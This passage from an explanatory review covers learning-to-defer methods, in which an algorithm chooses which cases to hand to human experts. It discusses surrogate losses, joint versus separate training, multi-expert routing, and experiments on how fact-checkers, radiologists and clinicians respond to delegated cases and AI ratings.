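| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Adapting to time helped with all three annotators, but checking their answers added at most 0.4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session, and a separate rule for each step did as well as the recurrent network. If this holds elsewhere, a hospital might get most of the benefit from a clock and good records of past shifts. However, the simulation favours this approach because the experts followed the same pattern in training and testing. When Mou and colleagues added an unexpected temporary drop in accuracy, checking answers helped more, but it still added only 0.58 points for annotator 454 when the drop was 15 percentage points.

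Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers, 200 from each. The recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the rule that ignored time, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. On chest X-rays, it raised the average AUC from 79.2% to 83.6%, but the radiologist was simulated, with a deliberately exaggerated decline over the week. On hate speech, with invented patterns of drift, it gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

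Feedback is also limited to the cases the system delegates. If it stops delegating to a tired radiologist, it can't find out when the radiologist has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies an extreme form of this problem, in which experts drift between perfect accuracy and guessing and are not always available. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally delegating a case just to test the expert. Each test uses a reading that could have gone to a case where the human was expected to do better, and is informative only if someone later establishes the right answer.

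## Should the algorithm be trained only for the cases it will keep?

The methods for predicting errors start from a finished algorithm and select which of its cases to delegate to humans. Engineers normally train that algorithm on every case, including those that humans will decide. They could instead train it for the cases it will keep, and choose the delegation rule in the same process. The best algorithm and rule chosen together are never worse than a ready-made algorithm with the best rule for it. But finding the best combination is hard, and doing so may bring little benefit when the algorithm is a large network.

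### What a simple model loses by learning every case

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the argument with two groups of cases, drawn as points on a plane. In the larger group, no straight line separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, but the human expert classifies them perfectly. In the smaller group, a straight line works well. Suppose the algorithm can only draw one straight line. If engineers fit it to all the points, it probably classifies neither group well. If they fit it to the smaller group alone and send the larger group to the expert, the system does as well as any system could. Adding a delegation rule to the line fitted to all the points can't achieve this, because that line still misclassifies many cases in the smaller group.

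Okati and colleagues proved a general version. When a model is the best of its kind on all cases together, no small change to its parameters lowers the total loss, because any improvement on some cases is offset by worse results on others. Once humans take over some of the cases, these effects usually no longer cancel out on the rest, so a small change would improve the system. But a model flexible enough to fit every kind of case as well as the data allow gains nothing by specialising, because it never had to fit some cases worse in order to fit others better.

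They also ran a test with 72 invented data points. The quantity to predict followed a shallow S-shaped curve over some stretches and a steep one over others, but the model could fit only a single S-shaped curve. The simulated humans' answers were noisy, more so on some stretches than on others. The loss was the average squared error.

| Cases used to train the model | Delegation rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|
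| All | None (full automation) | 0.0053 |
| All | Best rule for this model | 0.0020 |
| Those it will keep | Best rule for this model | 0.0009 |
| Those it will keep | Best rule for the model trained on all cases | 0.0031 |

Delegation removed about 60% of the loss, and training the model for triage removed more than half of the rest. The test favours specialising, since no single curve could fit the data. The best rules also depend on errors that nobody knows in deployment. The test shows that the gain can be large, but not how often it will be.

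### The first system that learned to defer

Madras and colleagues built the first system of this kind in 2017. For each case, their network produces a prediction and a probability π of passing the case to a human. Training minimises the average of

> (1 − π) × (network's loss) + π × (human's loss).

The training objective could include a penalty for unfairness, measured as the gap between two groups in the whole system's rates of misses and false alarms. If the human tends to be unfair to one group, the network can reduce the penalty by delegating fewer of that group's cases.

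They tested this on two sets of records. In one, the task was to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and the groups were Black and non-Black defendants. In the other, it was to predict whether patients had other serious illnesses, and the groups were people over and under 70. Records of real human decisions were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues trained a second network to play the human and gave it extra information. They simulated three kinds of decision-maker:

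- **Accurate but indifferent to fairness.** This one had an error rate of 24% on defendants, compared with 29% for an ordinary model, and 16% on patients, compared with 21%.
- **Highly biased.** They trained this one to widen the gap between the groups.
- **Inconsistent.** They flipped 30% of its answers about younger defendants or male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the model.

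With the first two, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a reject option that ignored the human. When the human was biased, the system delegated cases from the two groups at different rates. With the inconsistent human, it delegated more cases from the group that the human judged reliably, and the best versions were more accurate than either the human or the model alone. The lowest subgroup accuracy was also higher than with the reject option.

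We can learn little about real courts from the size of these gains, because the extra information about defendants was whether they had reoffended violently, so for some of them the simulated judge already knew the answer. The finding that the system adapts to human weaknesses is more credible, but adapting did not always require joint training. With the accurate human, fitting two cut-offs to a finished classifier worked about as well. This worked less well with the inconsistent human, because cut-offs on the classifier's score could not take account of a defendant's age or a patient's sex.

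### Delegation as an extra answer

Engineers can't train a network directly on its number of errors. A tiny change to the network usually leaves that number unchanged, so it gives the training procedure no indication of how to adjust the network. Engineers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag proposed treats "delegate" as one more possible answer. A network that chooses between ten kinds of object gets eleven outputs, which it converts into shares that add up to 1. It gives the answer with the largest share, or delegates if "delegate" has the largest. If p(y) is the share of the correct answer, the loss on a case is:

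> −log p(y) − [human is right] × log p(delegate)

The bracket equals 1 if the human answered the case correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term is small when the correct answer has a large share, and the second is small when "delegate" does. When the human was wrong, the bracket makes the second term zero, and the network is trained on the case as an ordinary classifier would be. When the human was right, raising one of the two shares leaves less for the other, and the loss is lowest when each is one half.

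Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is consistent. This means that with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, minimising the surrogate leads to the same decisions as minimising the errors themselves. The proof works out the best shares. If an answer is correct with probability a and the human is right with probability h, the best shares are:

> answer: a / (1 + h)
> delegate: h / (1 + h)

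The two shares have the same denominator, so comparing them amounts to comparing a with h. Take a yes-or-no case on which the algorithm's best answer is right with probability a = 0.90 and the human is right with probability h = 0.98. The best shares are 0.45 for that answer, 0.05 for the other answer and 0.49 for "delegate", so the system delegates. If a is 0.60 and h is 0.55, the best shares are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, so the system keeps the case.

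Consistency assumes that the model is not limited, but limited models were the reason for joint training. Mozannar and Sontag allowed only linear models in a test on synthetic data with two groups. Their consistent loss did no better than the approach of Raghu and colleagues, which trains the classifier and a predictor of human error separately and then compares them. Results improved by 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1) only when they dropped the first term of the loss on cases that the human got right, so that the classifier no longer had to fit those cases.

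They also tested the method on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 images, with simulated experts who knew some classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With all 50,000 training images, joint training beat the separate approach by 1.0 point on average. With only 2,000 images and an expert who knew five classes, joint training was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the separate approach. Specialisation may not explain all of the larger gain, because the separate approach has to train two networks on the same few images.

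With real annotators, the jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time and the separately trained one 95.1%. The annotators alone were right about 95.2% of the time, so the separate system was no more accurate than they were. But the joint system delegated 48% of the images, and the separate one only 21%. Delegating more was legitimate because the loss didn't account for human time, but an organisation with a fixed budget can't treat the 1.2-point difference as the benefit of joint training.

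The two approaches were about equally accurate on hate speech with simulated moderators. The chest X-ray test used a simulated radiologist who was always right about patients with a visible medical device and right 70% of the time about others. In that test, joint training raised the best achievable AUC by 1.6 to 4.3 points, depending on the condition.

### Alternating between the model and the rule

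Okati and colleagues avoid the extra answer. Their method keeps to the limit b on the share of delegated cases, and alternates between dividing the cases and training the model:

1. Train the model on all cases.
2. For each training case, subtract the human's loss from the model's loss.
3. Set aside the share b of cases with the largest differences, but none on which the model does better than the human.
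4. Train the model further on the remaining cases, then return to step 2.

Step 2 needs the correct answers, which are missing in deployment, so after the last round a second network learns to predict from the case alone whether the method would have set it aside. Okati and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, each round lowers the loss on the training data. The process can still stop at a division that no small change improves, even if a very different division would be better.

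They tried the method on 24,783 tweets, which people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and on 10,000 images of galaxies, which volunteers had sorted into two types. On both tasks, it had the lowest error rate of the five methods they compared. The most useful comparison is with a model trained on all cases and given a delegation rule fitted in the same way, because this isolates the effect of specialising. Results were best when humans could take up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxies.

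Those high shares partly reflect how the experiment defined ground truth. The correct answer was the most common human label, and the simulated human's answer was a random draw from the same labels. Each tweet had only three to five labels, so the person being scored had often helped decide the correct answer. On a yes-or-no question with three labellers, people who answered by tossing a coin would appear right 75% of the time. For galaxies, which had at least 30 labels each, the figure would be about 57% or less. The bias is therefore much stronger for tweets. When the method had no limit on delegation, it sent almost all tweets to humans but kept some of the galaxies. The comparison between training methods is less affected, since human accuracy was overstated in the same way for all of them.

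### Why larger models have less to gain

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives bounds on how much accuracy is lost by training the classifier first instead of jointly with the delegation rule. The bounds depend on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of cases for which the family can reproduce every possible pattern of "yes" and "no", which is 3 for straight lines on a plane. Let d be the VC dimension of the classifiers and r that of the delegation rules. With unlimited data, there is always some task on which training the classifier first lowers accuracy by at least 1/(d + 1). For suitably chosen families, the loss is never more than r/d.

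For straight lines, the first formula gives a worst-case loss of 25 percentage points. For classifiers with a VC dimension of 10,000 and delegation rules with a VC dimension of 100, the worst-case loss is between 0.01 and 1 percentage point. These figures don't predict the loss on a particular task. Even when the classifier is very flexible, humans may still be needed, for example because they have information it lacks. The theorem only suggests that engineers can train such a classifier without knowing how well the humans do.

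Separate training also makes better use of most organisations' data. A hospital may have 100,000 scans with a known diagnosis, of which its current radiologists have read only 2,000. It can train the classifier on all 100,000 and the delegation rule on the 2,000. Basic joint training needs a human answer for every case. In their test with real annotators, Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict which images people would get wrong, and filled in the missing answers with its predictions.

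Joint training is also computationally hard. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case in which the classifier and the delegation rule are both linear and some pair of them makes no errors. A computer can quickly find an error-free linear classifier on its own when one exists. For the pair, the paper proves that no fast method can guarantee an error rate noticeably below 50% unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the human always answers "no", for example, the system answers "yes" only where the classifier predicts "yes" and the rule does not delegate. Finding the pair then means learning a region bounded by two straight lines, a problem already known to be hard.

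They offered an exact method for moderately sized problems and a new surrogate loss for larger ones:

> −2 × log( p(y) + [human is right] × p(delegate) )

The shares are now inside the same logarithm. When the human is right, the network can bring the loss to zero by putting everything on the correct answer or everything on "delegate", so the loss no longer penalises it for ignoring a case that the human can handle. If a perfect pair exists within a suitable family of models, such as linear ones, minimising this loss leads to it, though training may still get stuck before reaching the minimum.

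Mozannar and colleagues then compared seven methods. The table gives the accuracy of six of them on invented data for which a perfect linear pair exists, and each one's average accuracy over nine tasks with real human answers.

| Method | Invented data | Nine real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's confidence only | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Separate predictors for algorithm and human | 91.8% | 86.2% |
| Extra-answer loss of Mozannar and Sontag | 89.1% | 85.4% |
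| Alternating method of Okati and colleagues | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| Loss based on Madras and colleagues | 99.2% | 83.6% |
| New loss of Mozannar and colleagues | 97.9% | 86.5% |

The right kind of joint training is far better on the invented data, but a plain confidence cut-off does as well as anything on the real tasks. Differences of less than a point mean little, because several of the datasets are small and four of the nine tasks use versions of the same image collection. The alternating method was also at a disadvantage because it works best with several human answers per case and had only one. Still, if specialising brought large gains on ordinary tasks, the results should have shown them. One possible reason they didn't is that eight of the nine tasks used networks already trained on other data. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the separate predictors first.

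### When the humans are not there

A specialised model may do very badly on the cases it was trained to leave to others. In the test with S-shaped curves, the specialised model was paired with a sensible delegation rule made for a different model, and it did worse than the model trained on all cases, which used its own rule. An organisation could create a similar mismatch by updating the model and keeping the old rule.

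Staff shortages create the same problem. If a clinic's doctors are away for a day, the clinic has to postpone the delegated scans or let the algorithm decide cases it was not trained on. A model trained on every case would make more errors on those scans than the doctors, but its training would have included similar ones. A model that specialises around one radiologist's strengths also may not suit that radiologist's replacement.

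Mozannar and colleagues propose a compromise that adds to their surrogate an ordinary classification loss on every case. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how far the model specialises. The compromise loses the guarantee of finding a perfect pair, but the delegated cases again contribute to training. For a clinic that can't be sure of its staffing, losing some accuracy on normal days seems a reasonable trade-off.

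### Fitting the rule afterwards

Joint training has a further weakness when consulting a human carries a fixed fee. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, traced it to the way the extra-answer loss handles the fee. With a fee, the loss rewards the network for giving some share to every answer, including wrong ones. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, the fee is worth 0.1 errors, and the expert is wrong about a case whose correct answer is certain. The best share for the correct answer is then only 0.10, and each wrong answer gets 0.009. Without the fee, these shares would be 1 and 0. The correct answer still comes first, so the loss remains consistent, but a network that learns from limited data can easily confuse answers whose shares are so close. (The analysis uses a slightly simplified version of the loss. In the original,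 the problem arises only on cases that the expert gets wrong.)

Two proposed remedies leave the fee for delegating out of the classifier's training. The first estimates the classifier's and the expert's chances of error once, then delegates when the classifier's chance exceeds the expert's plus the fee. The second freezes the trained classifier and trains a separate delegation rule for a given fee.

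They tested both remedies on three image collections. The expert was a larger image model that had learned only some of the classes. The remedies did better than joint training at most delegation rates, especially when the system delegated few cases. At high fees, the jointly trained systems did significantly worse than the small model deciding every case alone. The experts were programs, but the weakness is in the loss itself, so it should also appear with human experts. Both remedies still trained the classifier partly together with a predictor of the expert's errors. The results therefore support setting the fee after training more strongly than they support ignoring the expert during training.

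The first remedy is more practical for an organisation whose staffing changes from week to week, because the organisation can raise the fee until the number of delegated cases matches the hours available, without retraining anything. The alternating method builds the limit b into the model, so a large change in staffing would require a new model.

### Several experts and what it costs to ask them

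With several experts, the system also has to choose whom to ask. The obvious extension of the extra-answer loss gives each expert a separate output, but each output's share then shrinks as experts are added. Suppose the algorithm is right about a case with probability 0.95 and ten experts are each right with probability 0.90. The best shares are 0.095 for the algorithm's answer and 0.090 for each expert, so a 5-point difference in accuracy becomes a half-point difference in shares.

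Even with one expert, these shares are a poor guide to human accuracy. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* found that the extra-answer method does not give calibrated estimates of whether the expert will be right. When the shares are optimal, the human's chance of being right equals p(delegate) divided by 1 − p(delegate). If a network gives "delegate" a share of 0.6, the implied chance is an impossible 150%. The paper replaces the competing shares with a separate yes-or-no question for each answer and for the expert, which produces valid probabilities.

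*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) uses a similar separation for several experts. Its surrogate loss is a sum of independent parts, one for the correct answer and one for each expert's chance of being right. The system then picks the option with the highest estimated chance of being right. Raghu and colleagues did something close to this in 2019, but the newer paper adds a guarantee. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, the error rate is within a multiple of √ε of the best possible. The multiple is at least 2.8, so even when ε is 0.0001 the guarantee allows a gap of at least 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than most differences between methods on real tasks.

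Ordinary consistency also gives no guarantee for models of limited flexibility. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves bounds for the family of models in use when the predictor and the rule for choosing among several experts are trained together. Mozannar and colleagues had left open whether one surrogate loss could be consistent and find a perfect solution within a limited family whenever one exists. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives a loss with both properties for choosing among several predictors that are already trained.

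An organisation may also have to pay for the information that an expert uses. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose an expert and a source of advice together, such as a fraud analyst and an extra set of transaction records. They show that a natural way of combining the two choices can fail. Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second costs 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. But one product of two standard losses scores each expert by 2√(cost without advice × cost with advice), which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It therefore picks the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the high cost of using advice, even though the right choice uses none.

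Their own method uses one expert, working without advice, as a reference. It estimates how often every other option fails when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. If an option fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The reference's answer is available for every training case, so cases without paid advice are still useful for training. In tests on two datasets, training with every source of advice on every case gave the method the lowest average loss at each fee. When the budget for buying advice during training was fixed, buying only some of the sources for each case usually worked better than buying all of them for fewer cases.

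## How do people decide when a machine chooses their cases?

Nearly all tests so far have reused stored human answers, which assumes that people would judge a case the same way however it reached them. But people can infer something about a case from the fact that it was delegated, and delegation can change how hard they work on it. They may also see the algorithm's opinion, which they can follow too much or too little.

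### What a person can infer from receiving a case

Referable disease appeared in 11.6% of Krause and colleagues' eye photographs. Suppose a doctor reading such a set notices a faint mark that is three times as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones. The chance of disease is then about 28%. Now suppose an algorithm first clears the obviously healthy photographs, and 40% of the rest show disease. If the doctor sees the same mark in one of these, and it is as informative as before, the chance is about 67%. A doctor who refers patients when the chance of disease exceeds 50% should refer the second patient but not the first.

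Raghu and colleagues' formulation does not account for what people infer when a case is delegated to them. To predict the results of delegation, a planner also needs to know how people respond to those inferences.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this response in an experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, results updated August 2026). Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, knowing that about 65% were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated its estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

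The AI's rating, x, is the recalibrated estimate. If the system follows the AI, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and is right with probability x. When x is below 0.5, it answers "false" and is right with probability 1 − x. The accuracy of automation at each rating is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x. V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the rating x.

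To estimate V(x), Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 American adults online in July 2024 and had each judge 30 statements. For each statement, participants saw the AI's rating, could search the web, and used a slider to report how likely they thought the statement was to be true. Then they learned the right answer. Each correct classification earned 35 cents, and more accurate reports also raised the chance of winning $20.

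People were right 73.5% of the time overall, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but which did better depended on the AI's rating, x. At x = 0.5, where the rating is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time, so they had useful information of their own. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than they would have by copying the AI. At x = 0.24, for example, people were right about 73% of the time and the AI 76%.

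Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would never be less accurate than the AI, since they could always copy its rating. If people reasoned this well, automation could save time but not improve accuracy. The case for automating the confident ratings depends on people failing to make full use of them.

V(x) can also predict the results of untried policies if a person's accuracy depends only on the probability of truth that a message conveys. Under this assumption, telling someone that the rating is 0.7 would have the same effect as telling them that it is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances. If a system delegates a group of statements and people know only that 57% of those statements are true, their predicted accuracy is V(0.57), or 64%.

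Agarwal and colleagues used this to estimate how much people's inferences from delegation could matter. Suppose a system accepts every statement rated above 0.58 as true and delegates the rest without showing the ratings. If people judged the delegated statements as they did when they received every kind of statement, they would be right 61.2% of the time. If they took into account that most of the likely truths were gone, V predicts they would be right 65.3% of the time. Nobody has run this policy, so the four-point difference is only a prediction, but the same method did fairly well on the policies the researchers tested.

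### Five policies compared

In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The table shows the accuracy predicted from the July data, the accuracy of the whole system in September, and the average human time per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
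| Automate ratings below 0.33 and above 0.69, show the rating on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate ratings up to 0.39 and from 0.68, hide the rating on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the rating | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see no rating | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

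The best policy beat people with AI advice by 2.6 percentage points while using less than half their time. It also beat full automation by 1.6 points. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but 1.6 points is only 16 errors per 1,000 statements, and the predicted gain falls to 0.4 points with a leading model from 2026. Some apparent errors are also mistakes in the answer key. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 statements by hand, they disagreed with the label on three and could not settle another three.

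Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people who saw no rating. They did better than V predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people. If so, the assumption behind V is not quite true, since accuracy depends on which statements are in the pile as well as on the share that are true. People who saw every rating did 1.2 points worse in September than in July under the same policy, so some of the other discrepancies may come from differences between the two rounds.

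### Why the AI's rating added so little

Showing the rating on delegated statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's rating is not very informative for these statements. As the rating goes from 0.33 to 0.69, V falls from about 67% to 62% and then rises to 69%. A person should conclude nearly the same thing from a rating of 0.45 as from one of 0.55. Ratings near 0 or 1 would be much more useful, but under this policy the system decides those statements itself.

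By contrast, when people decided every case, seeing the ratings raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. So an organisation that cannot automate, perhaps because the law requires a human decision, has good reason to show people the ratings. Showing them as three coarse levels worked as well as showing exact numbers.

An organisation that can automate might prefer to hide the AI's ratings. Hiding them uses 20% less human time than showing them, because that policy automates a slightly wider range, and it is almost as accurate. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a formula that combined the AI's rating with the probabilities people reported. It was right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the best policy in the table.

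### Effort and overconfidence

People worked less when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated 1 than on one rated 0.5. Seeing a rating, compared with seeing none, reduced their time by 8%, their use of outside sources by 9% and their clicks on the search link by 11%.

Much of this was a reasonable way to save time. People cut about seven seconds on statements rated above 0.75 and only one second on those between 0.25 and 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's own information got noticeably worse only on statements rated below 0.25, where their chance of being right without the AI's help dropped by 2.7 points. Selective automation doesn't give people those statements anyway. The effect can be much larger in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI ratings reduced recruiters' effort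 by nearly 40%, enough to make their decisions worse than with a less precise AI.

Overconfidence lowered accuracy more than reduced effort did. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues modeled how participants combined their own information with the rating. In this model, accuracy would rise by 1.7 points if people were not overconfident in their own information, but by only 0.1 if they did not undervalue the AI. The model makes strong assumptions, such as that everyone combines the evidence in the same way, and this analysis was not preregistered.

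If people respond too little to a rating, a designer might exaggerate it, for example by showing 1 whenever the true rating is at least 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that people deciding every statement would then be right 74.7% of the time if they kept trusting the ratings. Once they learned what the ratings really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unaltered ratings.

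### When the AI's opinion makes experts worse

Fact-checkers recruited online may not behave like professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. At different times, the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The ground truth was the average judgment of five chest specialists.

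The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy did not improve on average, however, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, did make them more accurate.

Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities had no effect on average because it helped them when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but made them worse when the AI was uncertain. A system that delegates uncertain cases would therefore show its probabilities in the same kind of case where they did harm.

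Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two mistakes. The first is that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions only about a quarter of the weight they deserved. Underweighting alone could not make them less accurate, because their estimates would still move in the right direction. The harm comes from the second mistake, which is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist has read. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%. The AI, responding to the same shadow, reports 40%. If the disease is rare, the radiologist takes the 40% as new evidence for it and raises the estimate, despite having already counted the shadow. But if the AI usually reports 60% for shadows like this one, its 40% is a reason to lower the estimate.

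They calculated from these results who should decide whether a patient has an airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, humans should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's opinion. Radiologists who could combine the evidence correctly should see the AI's opinion far more often, so training might change the answer.

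The radiology experiment, unlike the fact-checking one, had no second round to test the recommended policy. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read a set of delegated X-rays the same way they read a mixed set. The AI was CheXpert, an academic algorithm from 2019, and a newer one would probably take over more cases. Still, both experiments support automating the cases where the AI is confident, and neither found much benefit from showing people its prediction on the others.

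Two experiments found different reasons why people use AI badly. In one, fact-checkers overrated their own information, while in the other, radiologists mainly underrated the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, and that amateurs may do the opposite. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in task, AI and method of analysis.

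### Telling people that the AI deferred

A system can hide its answer and still tell people that it has passed the case to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this message on 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs, all of which the AI had deferred (delegated). The message with each photograph varied at random. The table shows how often people were right (the two figures in the last column are calculated from averages in the paper).

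| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

People judged photographs more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred to them, and less accurately when they were shown its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred from the deferral that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, though the study did not record how long they took. People followed the AI's answer more when it was wrong, so seeing it lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs that the AI had misjudged and raised it by only 5.1 points on the others.

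The experiment probably exaggerates both effects. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. At that accuracy, the loss from showing the AI's answer without mentioning deferral shrinks from about 1.8 points to 0.7. The benefit of the deferral message may depend on the contrast between photographs with and without it, since participants saw it on only half of them and did not know that the AI had deferred the others too. In a real delegation system, people receive only deferred cases, and they can't concentrate harder than usual on every one.

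The same message had a worse effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients described in an online survey. Each patient was short of breath and could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination. The AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For half of the clinicians, the survey withheld all the AI's wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the survey withheld from this group.

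| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They also rated the cases as slightly harder when they saw the message. Jabbour and colleagues think some clinicians took a hidden prediction to mean that the condition was absent, or focused on other conditions because those predictions were still on the screen. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference properly.

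These clinicians' situation differed from that of the people looking for animals, because the AI deferred on part of a patient's case and gave its opinion on the rest. A system that delegates whole cases doesn't mix the two within a case. The clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the change. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about any replay of stored answers.

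### Who should do the choosing?

So far the algorithm has chosen which cases people see, but people can also choose when to use the algorithm, as when a driver decides whether to switch on an autopilot. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, treats these as separate forms of delegation. It also describes a compromise in which people and the AI agree in advance on the kinds of case where the AI can be trusted, and all other cases go to a person.

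People who choose their own cases need to know when they are likely to be wrong. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024) reports that Fügener and colleagues (2022) found that people often lacked the self-knowledge to delegate well, while AI usually had it. Similarly, in the fact-checking results, people who were certain that a statement was false were wrong 29% of the time, yet someone that certain sees no reason to hand the statement over. An algorithm's confidence can be just as misleading, but engineers can recalibrate it. Choosing also takes attention, because a person has to look at every case at least briefly before deciding whether to keep it.

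Even people with good self-knowledge may be unable to tell some cases apart. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, a shopper can leave a purchase to an AI agent. The shopper knows their own needs but not the state of the market, and the agent knows the market but not the shopper's needs. The grid below uses numbers from another example in the paper, read here as the highest price worth paying. All 16 combinations are equally likely.

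| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the squared difference between the price chosen and the right one. The shopper can see only the row, so their best choice alone is the row's average, which is 12 for needs A, B and D and 40 for need C. This gives an average loss of 204. An agent trained on every case chooses each column's average and has a loss of 202. If the shopper keeps need C, where they are always right, and delegates the rest, the loss falls to 54.5.

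The designer can do much better by training the agent only on needs A, B and D. Its prices then become about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, and the loss of the pair falls to 5.3. On its own, this agent would have a loss of about 268, which is worse than the earlier agent's, even though it works better with a person. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best agent for working alone and the best agent for working with a person can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that finding the best agent for the pair is NP-hard in general, though they give fast methods for some special cases. A designer can instead keep retraining the agent on whatever people delegate to it. This often worked well in their simulations, but it can get stuck on a design that is not the best.

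This is the same specialisation that joint training is meant to produce, and it carries the same risk. In the model, the shopper knows who does better on average for each need. But if the shopper wrongly delegates need C, the specialised agent's loss on it is about 1,049, compared with 590 for the ordinary agent and zero for the shopper. Fügener and colleagues' finding suggests that such mistakes would be common.

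The grid also shows what happens when the agent chooses which purchases to delegate. The agent is always right in market 3, so it keeps those purchases and delegates the others. If the shopper still chooses 12 for needs A, B and D, the average loss is 57. But a shopper who knows how the agent chooses can infer that the market is not 3, and that the right price for those needs is either 0 or 8. Choosing the new average, about 2.7, reduces the loss to 8. That is close to the specialised agent's 5.3, although the shopper decides three quarters of the purchases instead of one quarter. Nearly all of the improvement depends on the shopper knowing which cases the agent keeps. An organisation can tell its staff this.

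## How has case-by-case automation performed in medicine?

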